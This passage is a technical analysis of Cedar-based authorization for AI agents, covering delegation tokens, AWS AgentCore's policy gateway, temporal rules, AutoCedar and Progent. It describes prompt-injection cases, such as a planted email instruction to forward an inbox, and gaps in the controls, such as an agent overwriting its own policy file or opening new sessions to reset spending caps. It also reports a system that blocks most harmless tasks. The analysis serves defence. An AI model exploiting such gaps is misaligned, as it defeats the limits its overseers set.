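The enforcement point must also compile the two policies into a formula itself and confirm that the proof is about that formula. Otherwise an attacker could attach a valid proof about two harmless policies. So it still needs Cedar's compiler and the schema, although a smaller proof checker replaces the solver. The proof also has to fit into the token. Niyikiza recommends limits of 64 KiB for a token and 256 KiB for a chain, and it is unclear whether proofs for Cedar's formulas would stay within them.

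A different design avoids writing new policies for each delegation. *Delegation as Data* (2026) describes a demonstration with the OpenClaw agent in which a fixed set of Cedar policies enforces delegations that the system stores as data. In the payment example, each agent could have an attribute called `limit`:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource in Group::"approved"
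) when {
  context.amount <= 1000 &&
  context.amount <= principal.limit
};
```

The solver treats the limit as an unknown, so one check shows that this rule is contained in the parent policy for every limit. To delegate, the system only stores a number. But the proof does not compare one agent's limit with another's. An agent with a limit of 200 could give its helper a limit of 500, and both would still be within the parent policy. The code that stores the limits has to prevent this by comparing them.

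### Cedar policies in OAuth tokens

The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests defines a field, `authorization_details`, for structured descriptions of what a client may do. *Cedar Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Cecchetti, 2024) proposes putting Cedar policies in this field. The client sends the policy set it is requesting, and the authorization server returns the policy set it grants. One example permits a payment of exactly 123.50 euros to a named merchant.

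The server may return policies that are "less permissive" than the client requested, but Cecchetti defines neither this relation nor a way to test it. The sample reply repeats a requested policy word for word, so it doesn't illustrate the relation either. A containment check would need to account for which schema applies and whether a forbid rule in one entry also restricts the other entries, but the proposal specifies neither. The security section is only a placeholder, and the draft expired in August 2024.

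*Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same field for Rego policies. Rego is harder to use for tokens that agents narrow themselves, because containment is undecidable for the full language.

Interest in the subject has grown since Cecchetti's proposal. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the OAuth group's June 2026 charter explicitly includes agents that act for users, and that several dozen individual drafts now cover some part of agent identity or delegation.

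A Cedar extension for Niyikiza's tokens could use a text rule. The child would have to contain all of the parent's rules unchanged, and every rule it added would have to be a forbid rule. A helper limited to suppliers and 200 would carry the parent policy together with this rule:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource
) unless {
  context.amount <= 200 &&
  resource in Group::"suppliers"
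};
```

Together, the two rules allow exactly the same payments as the second child policy. The enforcement point would parse both policy sets and compare them rule by rule, without a solver or a time limit. Containment would hold even for requests that do not match the schema, because adding a forbid rule can never cause a denied request to be allowed. If the new rule's condition caused an error, the helper might have more authority than its delegator intended, but never more than the parent policy allows.

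## Cedar between agents and their tools

The token formats above send the permission along with each call. The Policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, instead keeps Cedar policies in one place, and a gateway checks each tool call against them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview on 2 December 2025. General release followed in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

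### One tool call through the gateway

The gateway offers an agent its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for listing and calling tools. A policy engine stores the Cedar policies and applies them at every gateway the customer attaches to it.

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows one refund from the agent to the decision. The agent calls a refund tool and sends a signed access token that identifies the user. The gateway combines the two into a Cedar request:

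| Part of the request | Where it comes from | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | the token's subject | user-123 |
| Principal's tags | the token's other claims | username "refund-agent", role "admin" |
| Action | the tool's name | RefundTool__process_refund |
| Resource | the gateway | the refund gateway |
| `context.input` | the tool's arguments | order 12345, amount 450 |

A call from the username "refund-agent" for a refund below $500 goes through because a permit rule allows it. The gateway blocks any call that no permit rule matches, which is Cedar's usual default.

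The model has no control over the token's claims, but it writes the tool's arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* draws this distinction and recommends policies that limit the arguments. Such a policy can keep a refund below $500 but cannot check whether the customer asked for one.

The principal is whoever the token identifies, and that may not be the agent. If an agent and its helper call the gateway with the same user's token, no policy can treat them differently. A policy can give the helper less authority only if the helper has its own token, or at least a different claim.

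The service generates the Cedar schema from the gateway's list of tools, as AWS's *Schema constraints* explains. Each tool becomes an action, and its declared parameters become typed fields of `context.input`. The resource is always a gateway, and policies cannot use entity types from outside AgentCore. The parent policy in the payment example therefore has no direct equivalent, because it treats payees as entities and needs a group called "approved". Here the payee is only a string among the arguments, so the policy has to list the approved names:

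```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayTool___send_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/payments"
) when {
  ["Kite Print", "Dorn Tools"].contains(context.input.payee) &&
  context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

This makes the flaw in the first child policy easier to see. If the child's list of suppliers includes Harbor Paper and the parent's doesn't, anyone who reads both lists can find the counterexample. But approving a new payee now requires editing a policy, while in the original example a clerk only had to change the data.

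### Tools the agent never sees

When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would refuse for all arguments. It finds these tools by partial evaluation, evaluating a rule with the known values filled in and the others left open. For a user who isn't "refund-agent", the refund rule's condition is false for every amount, so the gateway hides the refund tool. For "refund-agent", the condition reduces to `context.input.amount < 500`, which some amounts satisfy, so the tool stays on the list.

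Hiding forbidden tools from an agent prevents some pointless calls and keeps the tools' descriptions out of its input. The model can still call a hidden tool if the name appears in a document, an old conversation or a planted instruction. That call fails because the gateway checks it against the policies, which it does whether or not the tool is listed. AWS therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that hiding tools eliminates a whole class of risk because an agent can't try to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists.

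### Policies drafted from plain English

Customers can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English and have a language model draft the Cedar. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives an example in which "Allow principal with username 'refund-agent' to process refunds", limited to amounts under $500, becomes the refund rule above. The guide warns against vague conditions, such as a "reasonable" amount, and against "A or B and C", which can be read two ways. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes drafts after seven days unless the customer turns them into policies.

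Each draft goes through two checks. The first validates it against the schema, which catches references to tools and parameters that don't exist. The second uses Cedar's solver-based analysis to look for rules that permit or deny everything and for conditions that no request can satisfy. The results guide corrections to the draft.

AWS gives an example of each kind of mistake. One rule was meant to permit refunds for customers whose tier is "Gold" or "Platinum", but it uses "and" instead of "or", so it never permits anything. Another permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, which covers every order. The analysis can also examine rules together. In a third example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule makes sense alone, but the second blocks everything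 the first allows.

These checks are closely related to containment:

| Finding | Equivalent question |
|---|---|
| The policy permits everything | Does it contain the policy that permits everything? |
| The policy permits nothing | Is it contained in the policy that permits nothing? |
| A rule has no effect | Are the policy sets with and without the rule equivalent? |

The first two checks compare the draft with the two extremes, and the third compares the policy set with itself. None compares the draft with what the administrator wanted. If the administrator asked for 500 and the model writes 5000, the rule still permits some refunds and denies others, and it passes.

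An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a smaller error of this kind. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule requires an amount below 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. This error is safer because it makes the rule too strict, but the same checks would miss one that made it too permissive.

AWS says that combining a language model with analysis "significantly improves the accuracy" of drafts, but gives no figures. It also says that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". The documented checks fall short of this because they prove only that a policy avoids certain recognisable mistakes.

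### When the checks run

Policies that customers write or edit directly go through similar checks. AWS's *Policy create and update* documents two modes. In both, the service validates the policy against the schema for all gateways attached to the engine. In FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS mode, it also analyses the policy together with every other policy in the engine, and rejects it if the result is too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. AWS's *CreatePolicy* states that this mode is the default.

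AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the other mode, IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS. The guide says that only the schema checks run, while the reference page says that the analyser runs but doesn't block the policy. Either way, a customer who selects this mode can deploy a policy that permits everything.

The guide's example of a policy that passes strict mode reads the amount from `context.amount`, but according to the schema page, tool arguments are available only under `context.input`. A customer who copies the example will probably get a validation error.

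### Asking for containment between two policies

The managed service has no documented way for a customer to choose two policies and check whether one is contained in the other. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*, in a version from before August 2026, lists the permissions for the service's operations, which include creating, generating and evaluating policies but not comparing them. AWS's article on choosing Cedar shows a comparison, but says the feature is available as an open-source command-line tool.

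The article's example shows why customers might want this comparison. A rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. A developer changes the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount when it previously did not. The tool labels the new policy set "more permissive". The checks in the managed service would not flag the change, since the new rule neither permits everything nor permits nothing.

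A customer can run the tool outside AWS before each update. The comparison must use the same schema as the gateway and include every policy that the engine enforces. It must leave out policies in log-only mode, which AWS provides for testing a rule's effect without enforcing it. If the comparison included a log-only forbid rule, it could wrongly treat requests as blocked and prove containment that doesn't hold for the enforced policies.

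Another way to enforce an upper limit is to put a forbid rule in the engine, like the earlier one for unapproved payees but with the limit of 1000 added. The policy set then stays within the limit no matter what permit rules people or models add later, as long as the forbid rule is active and requests match the schema.

AWS's permissions can help protect such a rule. ManageAdminPolicy covers wildcard policies that apply across gateways, and ManageResourceScopedPolicy covers policies for particular gateways. A company could let its central security team write the limit as a wildcard policy and give each development team only ManageResourceScopedPolicy. It would also have to ensure that the development teams cannot delete the limit or detach the engine.

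### Limits of the engine and custom code

AWS's *Limitations* lists the main restrictions. Policies can't use regular expressions or floating-point numbers, and decimals have at most four places. A single policy can be up to 10 KB, and all policies for one resource can total up to 200 KB. An engine can hold up to 1,000 policies. The schema for all tools on all attached gateways must stay under 400 KB, twice the limit given in the older *Policy Overview*.

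The size limit matters for the payment example, which now depends on a list of names. If each name takes about 20 characters, a 10 KB policy has room for roughly 500 names. A company with more payees would have to split the list between several rules or keep it outside the policy.

Customers can write interceptors, functions that run at the gateway, to handle anything Cedar can't express or look up. A request interceptor runs before the Cedar policies and can change the request, as HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains. The policies then apply to the changed request, which is also the version the tool receives. A response interceptor runs after the tool and, according to AWS, can remove or add information before the agent sees the result.

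In the payment example, a request interceptor could look up the payee and record whether the company has approved it. Since policies read the tool's arguments, the tool would have to declare a parameter for this, such as `payee_approved`. The model could also set this parameter, so the interceptor must overwrite the value on every call.

A solver can compare two policies that use `payee_approved`, but it treats the value as given. It doesn't check whether the interceptor, which is ordinary program code, looked up the right payee. According to AWS, interceptors can also enforce their own access rules for particular tools, operations or parameters. If a company has rules in both its interceptors and its Cedar policies, comparing the policies covers only some of those rules.

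Since June 2026, policies can also use the results of Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filters for harmful content and sensitive information (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how such filters return a score, for example for the likelihood of a prompt attack. A Cedar rule compares this score with a threshold exactly, but the decision is only as reliable as the filter.

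### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. The engine records each call and its outcome. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood translates each condition about earlier calls into a field of the Cedar context and fills it in from this record before Cedar evaluates the request.

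Cedar's analysis tools do not support these temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language to keep Cedar analysable. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but the tools cannot analyse a policy set as a whole if it contains even one temporal condition.

A customer can keep part of the guarantee by writing the permit rules in plain Cedar, proving that they stay within a limit, and using temporal conditions only in additional forbid rules. Adding a forbid rule never allows a new request, so the proof still holds for the larger policy set.

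Temporal rules also make new mistakes possible. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers, where an agent starts three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks the others. A rule that adds up requests denies the third. The two rules differ by one word, and both look correct to someone who assumes the calls arrive one at a time.

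Another gap, documented by AWS, is that a cap applies to each session rather than to the agent. The engine keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's ID, so an agent that can start a new session can return its total to zero. A time window can be at most 24 hours, and an engine can hold up to 25 temporal policies.

### Cedar inside the agent framework

Strands Agents, AWS's open-source framework for building agents, can evaluate Cedar policies in the agent's own process. Jinno (2026) tested this in July on an agent built with Claude Haiku 4.5, in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*. As in AgentCore, the tool's name becomes the action and its arguments go into the context. The resource has a fixed value, and the developer supplies functions that identify the user and add facts such as the user's role.

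In the first test, an agent had one tool for searching and another for deleting records, and the policy permitted only the search. When Jinno asked it to do both, the search ran and the framework blocked the deletion before the tool's code started. In another test, an administrator could delete a record but an analyst could not. These tests show that the feature works for ordinary requests, but Jinno did not try to get around it.

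A third test limited the number of emails. The framework counts the calls to each tool and puts the count into the context, and the policy required `call_count < 3`. The agent sent two emails and failed on the third, because the count includes the current call. Cedar's analysis can handle such a rule because the solver treats the count as an unknown integer. It could prove that a policy with `call_count < 3` is contained in one with `call_count < 5`, but the framework must still count the calls correctly.

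By default, the framework checks only the syntax of a policy. When Jinno also passed in the tool definitions, it caught a deliberate misspelling of "search" at startup. A setting determines whether the framework raises an error, rejects the call or lets it proceed when the function that identifies the user fails. Jinno recommends rejecting the call.

According to Jinno, Strands Agents rejects a call whenever evaluating the policy causes an error. Cedar itself only ignores the faulty rule, which is how the overflow in the earlier fee example let a huge payment through. Rejecting the call is safer, but it differs from how Cedar's analysis treats errors. Suppose one rule in the parent policy permits a call and another causes an error. The analysis counts the call as allowed by the parent, but Strands Agents would reject it. A child policy that the analysis has proved to be contained in the parent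 could therefore allow a call that Strands Agents would reject under the parent.

Jinno also replaced the policy file while the agent was running. After a call to `reload()`, the same agent could delete records. The framework checks that the new file is valid but does not compare it with the old one, so a containment check would have to run before the reload.

Because the check runs inside the agent's process, it needs no network call and covers local tools that never pass through a gateway, but it is also easier to bypass. An agent with a tool for writing files might be able to overwrite its own policy, which would take effect at the next reload or restart. AgentCore keeps its policies outside the agent, but as Jinno points out, that helps only if the gateway is the only route to the tools. A system can also use both the in-process check and the gateway.

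### Delegation as data under fixed policies

In Phil Windley's OpenClaw demonstration, the main agent creates a record before it starts a sub-agent, as *Delegation as Data* describes. The record lists the permitted actions and an expiry time, and it can restrict file paths or commands. When the sub-agent tries to act, the enforcement point does the following:

1. It finds the record for the sub-agent's session.
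2. It checks that the record has not expired.
3. It checks that the record includes the requested action.
4. It adds the record's contents to the Cedar context.
5. It sends the request to Cedar with a principal of type SubAgent, which is separate from the main agent's type.

Windley states that the main agent cannot delegate authority it does not have. But none of these five steps compares the record with the main agent's own authority, so the guarantee has to come from the fixed policies. Suppose they include this rule:

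```
permit (
  principal is SubAgent,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource
) when {
  context.isDelegated &&
  context.delegatedActions.contains("send_payment")
};
```

If the main agent may pay only approved payees up to 1000, it can create a record that lists only send_payment, without those limits. The sub-agent can then pay anyone any amount.

To rule this out, let $S(x,r)$ mean that the fixed policies allow a sub-agent with record $r$ to make the call $x$, and let $A(x)$ mean that they allow the main agent to make it. The sub-agent stays within the main agent's authority, whatever the record contains, if

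$$\text{no } x \text{ and } r \text{ satisfy } S(x,r) \land \lnot A(x)$$

The record is part of the context, so one check covers every possible record. For the rule above, a solver would return a counterexample containing a record and a payment to an unapproved payee. Adding a forbid rule that applies the main agent's limits to both types of principal removes all such counterexamples.

Cedar's comparison needs the same principal on both sides, so the developer has to copy the main agent's rules, change the principal type in the copy to SubAgent, and compare the sub-agent's rules with that copy. The developer has to repeat the proof only when the policies or the schema change.

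The formula assumes that all main agents have the same authority. If one has a limit of 1000 and another a limit of 200, the second agent's helpers could spend up to 1000. To prevent this, each record must identify the agent that created it, and the policies must apply that agent's limit to the helper.

Enforcing a delegation also depends on the data and the code that handles it. The enforcement point must take the delegation's details from the stored record, never from the sub-agent's message, and must refuse the call if there is no record. A sub-agent must not be able to change its record or act under the main agent's session. Cedar's `like` operator accepts only patterns written in the policy, not patterns stored in a record. Unless the record lists exact paths, the enforcement point must do the path matching and pass the result to Cedar.

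Even if all this holds, the main agent can still give a helper all of its own permissions. Windley lets the main agent, guided by its prompts, decide the scope of each delegation, and calls this an intentional simplification. He suggests that regulated organisations might add policies about what an agent may delegate, or require human approval.

His demonstration has only one level of delegation. If sub-agents could delegate further, the check on the fixed policies would not keep a helper within the authority of the sub-agent that created it, because the check cannot compare their stored limits. The enforcement point could compare the two limits, which is easy for numbers and lists, or test each call against every limit in the chain, as services do with the conditions in a macaroon.

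## Policies written by language models and checked by a solver

AgentCore's checks on drafted policies find recognisable mistakes, but they don't compare a draft with what the administrator wanted. AutoCedar, a research system by Vatsa and colleagues, derives limits from written requirements before a language model writes the policy, then checks the draft against those limits. Progent, another research system, checks each policy update that a model proposes for a running agent against the policy already in force.

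### Building the target before the policy

Vatsa and colleagues illustrate AutoCedar with a web app in which a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream a track after its release, and the app denies everything else. AutoCedar turns these sentences into floors (requests the final policy must allow) and ceilings (the most it may allow). Each floor or ceiling is a short Cedar policy used only for checking.

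1. If the app has no Cedar schema, the model proposes one, a declaration at a time.
2. The model maps each sentence to the requests it constrains. Here, being in the band and being the producer are separate ways to qualify for a download, and the embargo restricts both.
3. For each condition, the model writes one Cedar rule that expresses nothing else, such as `principal.isProducer`.
4. AutoCedar combines the conditions into floors and ceilings by fixed rules, without the model.

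A reviewer, either a person or another language model, must approve the results of the first three steps. Each condition appears in plain English next to its source sentence, so the reviewer never has to judge a whole policy at once.

With $b$ for "is in the album's band", $r$ for "is the producer" and $e$ for "the track is under embargo", the target for downloads is:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Floors:}\quad & b \land \lnot e, \qquad r \land \lnot e\\
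\text{Ceiling:}\quad & (b \land \lnot e) \lor (r \land \lnot e)
\end{aligned}$$

The ceiling equals the union of the two floors because the requirements deny everything they don't list. If the requirements left open who else may download, the ceiling would be just $\lnot e$, and the final policy could let other people download. When a document leaves this unclear, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify.

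At this stage, the solver already rejects any condition that no request can meet or that every request meets, and it finds conditions that contradict each other. But it can't detect a misreading. For example, a schema might record only that a user's role is "band member", which would let a member of any band download the album. Only the reviewer can catch this, because every later check uses the schema's vocabulary.

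### Returning counterexamples to the model

AutoCedar then fixes the target, and the model writes a complete policy $P$ from the schema and a plain-English summary of the floors and ceilings. For each floor $F$, and each ceiling $C$ on a set of requests $S$, Cedar's analysis checks that

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{allowed}(F) \subseteq \text{allowed}(P)\\
&\text{allowed}(P) \cap S \subseteq \text{allowed}(C)
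\end{aligned}$$

AutoCedar also checks that no rule ends in a run-time error. If a check fails, it sends the model a message with the name of the check, any counterexample and the direction in which to change the policy. The direction is to tighten the policy after a failed ceiling check and to loosen it after a failed floor check. Without it, a model might loosen a policy that already allows too much.

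Vatsa and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting the embargo rule from a correct policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the message to the model included an instruction to tighten the policy's conditions. The model can't change the target to make a draft pass. By default, AutoCedar returns no policy after 20 failed attempts.

AutoCedar does not strictly need this last stage for targets it builds itself. Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors gives a valid policy that always passes. The difficult part is therefore getting the target right. The model has to search only when the target comes from elsewhere and requires, for instance, that the policy allow at least one request of some kind without specifying which.

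### Success with given targets and with new ones

The researchers' benchmark, CedarBench, has 221 tasks, each with a ready-made schema and target. Seventy-nine are variations on official Cedar examples and 142 are new. GPT-5.5 on a low setting solved every task in an average of 1.67 rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every task in an average of 2.51. The average cost was under five cents per task.

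A comparison on 100 of the tasks, all with GPT-5.5, shows how much the feedback contributed:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average failed checks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and requirements, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Schema and target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Raw output from Cedar's tools, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's messages, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

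Vatsa and colleagues separately tested whether AutoCedar can build a correct target, which these results do not measure. They prepared 200 requirements with reference policies and withheld the reference policies from the model. GPT-6-Luna wrote a policy equivalent to the reference in 178 cases with AutoCedar and in 132 when it wrote the policy directly. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish.

The other 19 policies passed every check against their own targets but differed from the reference. In 16 of them, a floor required access that the reference denied. In two, a ceiling excluded legitimate access, and one policy had both errors. So 17 of the 200 policies were certified but granted too much access. Vatsa and colleagues had a language model write the requirements from structured specifications, which made them unusually explicit, so real documents may produce more such errors.

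They also derived 316 requests with known answers from three existing collections of requirements, for course registration, conference management and health records. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of these requests, and its policies decided 268 correctly. With direct generation, the schemas could express 253, and the policies decided 109 correctly. Most of the difference comes from the health records, where direct generation decided only 51 of the 189 expressible requests correctly. On the other two collections, it decided 58 of 64 correctly.

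### What the certificate leaves to the reviewer

AutoCedar's certificate establishes that a policy meets its target, but not that the target matches what the organisation wants. It also doesn't cover actions that the requirements never mention. Suppose the requirements cover only send_payment, but the schema also has an action for adding payees. A draft policy that lets everyone add payees would pass, because no ceiling applies to that action. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that no check of the target rejects such a rule. AutoCedar could close this gap by adding a deny-all ceiling for each action the requirements leave out.

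Nobody has yet measured how well people perform as AutoCedar's reviewers. The researchers asked 14 participants to compare finished policies, not to approve conditions as a reviewer would, and the participants preferred AutoCedar's policies in 82 of 98 answers. If the reviewer is a language model, a shared misunderstanding can pass through every stage, and the solver will enforce it.

### How Progent compares policy updates

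*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which the right permissions change while the agent works. A Progent policy lists rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. As in Cedar, forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks a call that matches no rule.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first policy from this request alone, allowing only a search for that email. The list requires the agent to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a second policy that adds three tools. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes a third policy that allows messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

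Progent uses the SMT solver Z3 to compare each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$:

$$\text{allowed}(P') \subseteq \text{allowed}(P)$$

If this holds, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise Progent treats it as an expansion, which needs approval. In the example, the third policy is a narrowing and the second is an expansion, as is any update that allows forwarding the inbox. Replacing one permitted recipient with another also counts as an expansion, because it adds at least one call. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

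As a further precaution, a model first decides whether a tool call might require a policy update, without seeing the tool's result. A model reads the result and drafts the new policy only after that decision.

The rules can use regular expressions. A solver cannot decide every comparison when the patterns contain backreferences, although Shi and colleagues state that it can always do so. A safe implementation must therefore ban backreferences or treat an "unknown" answer from the solver as an expansion of permissions.

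*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates might relax constraints when tool results contain malicious prompts. With the containment test, such a relaxation takes effect only if the approver accepts it.

### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, where agents handle tasks such as banking and email while tool results contain planted instructions. GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, excluding two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without a defence.

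In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. This is a harsh test of the whole system, but the solver's verdicts had no effect on which policies applied, so the 1.0% shows how well GPT-4o writes policies rather than how much the containment check adds.

Other settings are more informative about the check. With only the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Rejecting all expansions gave the lowest attack success rate of any automatic setting. Human approval reduced the rate to zero, assuming a careful user who would reject malicious recipients and never allow unrestricted transfers.

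Only 6% of updates were expansions, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a sign that approval would require little effort from users. The share could also be low because the first policies were too broad and so rarely needed expanding. Progent doesn't compare the first policy with anything, so if the task is to pay 180 and the model writes a limit of 1000, every later policy can keep that limit without approval.

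### Progent on other tests

Other researchers have since tested Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that 24 of 629 AgentDojo attacks (3.8%) succeeded against an adapted version, which completed 59 of 97 tasks when not under attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, the attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 1.5% for fixed attacks to 3.6% for generated ones. Progent therefore resists attacks fairly well, but its effect on ordinary work varies more.

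Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, compared Progent with their own system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often depend on third-party instructions that an agent finds along the way. These are their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | none | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
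| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn | none | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Progent also lost most of its task completion on AgentDyn with the three other models tested. The benchmark's own paper, *AgentDyn* (2026), reports sharp drops for every defence it ran on GPT-4o. A containment check can identify an update that adds a permission, but it can't determine whether a legitimate instruction or an attack prompted the update when both arrive in tool results.

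How much utility Progent loses depends on the setup, however. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports 93.7% utility for Progent in a comparison based on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but 69.2% on its own benchmark. SecureClaw, ActGov and Agent-Sentry all compete with Progent, so their developers had no strong reason to tune it carefully.

### Other generated policies and what their checks compare

In ActGov, a language model also drafts rules and a solver checks them, but before deployment. The solver, Z3, searches for a situation in which the rules allow a call that violates a preset safety assertion, such as "no outbound action based on untrusted content". The assertions set an upper limit on what the rules may allow. At run time, a language model classifies where each argument came from, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes in that classification.

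Its good results on AgentDyn need some qualification, because GPT-5.5 first refined the rules on half of the benchmark's attack cases, over ten rounds and with human review. The test used the other half. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to generate Cedar policies from an agent's instructions. Cedar's tools check for invalid, contradictory and empty policies, and a second model judges whether the policies match the instructions, since there is no reviewed policy to compare them with. The researchers replayed recorded runs of agents that handle medical records against the generated policies. In three versions of the ordinary tasks, the policies blocked 89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86 runs that tried to write to a record.

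Mondl and colleagues see this as evidence that their policies cover more of the written rules than handwritten code does. Many blocks may well be correct, since the rules require confirmation before a write and the agents often hadn't obtained it. But a policy that denied every write would have scored even higher, and the test didn't measure whether an agent could still complete its tasks. A floor requiring the policy to allow properly confirmed writes would rule out a policy that denies them all.

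*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. A model extracts permissions from a task description, and a solver then checks each action against security rules. The system made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases, but on the two largest sets of tasks it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless ones. Blocking everything would have scored 92.6% on one of these sets, where FAVA scored 90.8%, and would have matched FAVA's score on the other. FAVA decided all 225 remaining cases correctly, including the harmless ones. Its gateway deliberately blocks tasks that look sensitive or ambiguous, even when the solver finds no violation.

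Two other designs set an explicit outer limit on permissions. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a model writes short-lived permissions that may only narrow what the user has authorized, and a deterministic program checks them. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) requires every action to satisfy both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application.

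Shivakumar and colleagues also show that when permissions get used up, widening one can break a task. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and the system tries these permissions in that order. If someone extends the first to also cover A, deleting A uses it up and the agent can no longer delete B. In a test set of revisions, their checks certified all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Agenra does not try to infer the user's intent, so the application has to supply it correctly.

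### Whether a trusted limit has to come first

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice for 180 from Kite Print, an approved payee. The company's outer limit is the parent policy, which allows payments of up to 1000 to approved payees. A model drafts this rule for the task:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_payment",
  resource in Group::"approved"
) when {
  context.amount <= 900
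};
```

The draft passes the containment check because it covers the same payees as the parent policy with a lower limit. But the task needs only a single payment of 180 to one payee, and the draft lets the agent pay 900 to any approved payee. An approved supplier could hide an instruction in a document and get the agent to pay for work the supplier never did. The check does not prevent this because the company's limit already allowed that payment.

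With $p$ for the payee and $m$ for the amount, a second ceiling could rule this out:

$$p = \text{Kite Print} \land m \le 180$$

The draft now fails the check, with a counterexample such as a payment of 900 to Dorn Tools. The second ceiling applies to each call separately, so it would still allow the agent to pay the same invoice twice. Someone also has to supply that ceiling. If the drafting model writes it after reading the invoice, an instruction planted there can influence both the draft and its limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this a circularity, because the model writes the policy that controls it. One remedy the survey suggests is to show the user a readable scope to approve, narrow or reject.

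So a guarantee about a model's draft requires a trusted limit. The limit can be written during the work, and AutoCedar builds one from parts that a model drafts. But a trustworthy reviewer must approve the limit before the check can guarantee anything. Policies can still reduce risk without a limit. Progent's first policies had none and stopped most attacks, although that result depends on how well the model writes policies and on which attacks the benchmark contains.

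Once a trusted limit exists, the company can enforce it with a forbid rule, as in AgentCore, so safety no longer depends on the containment check. The check is still useful because it finds a faulty draft before the agent starts work and gives the model a specific request that the draft gets wrong. Checking against a floor can also show that the draft would stop the agent from doing its task, which a forbid rule can't do.

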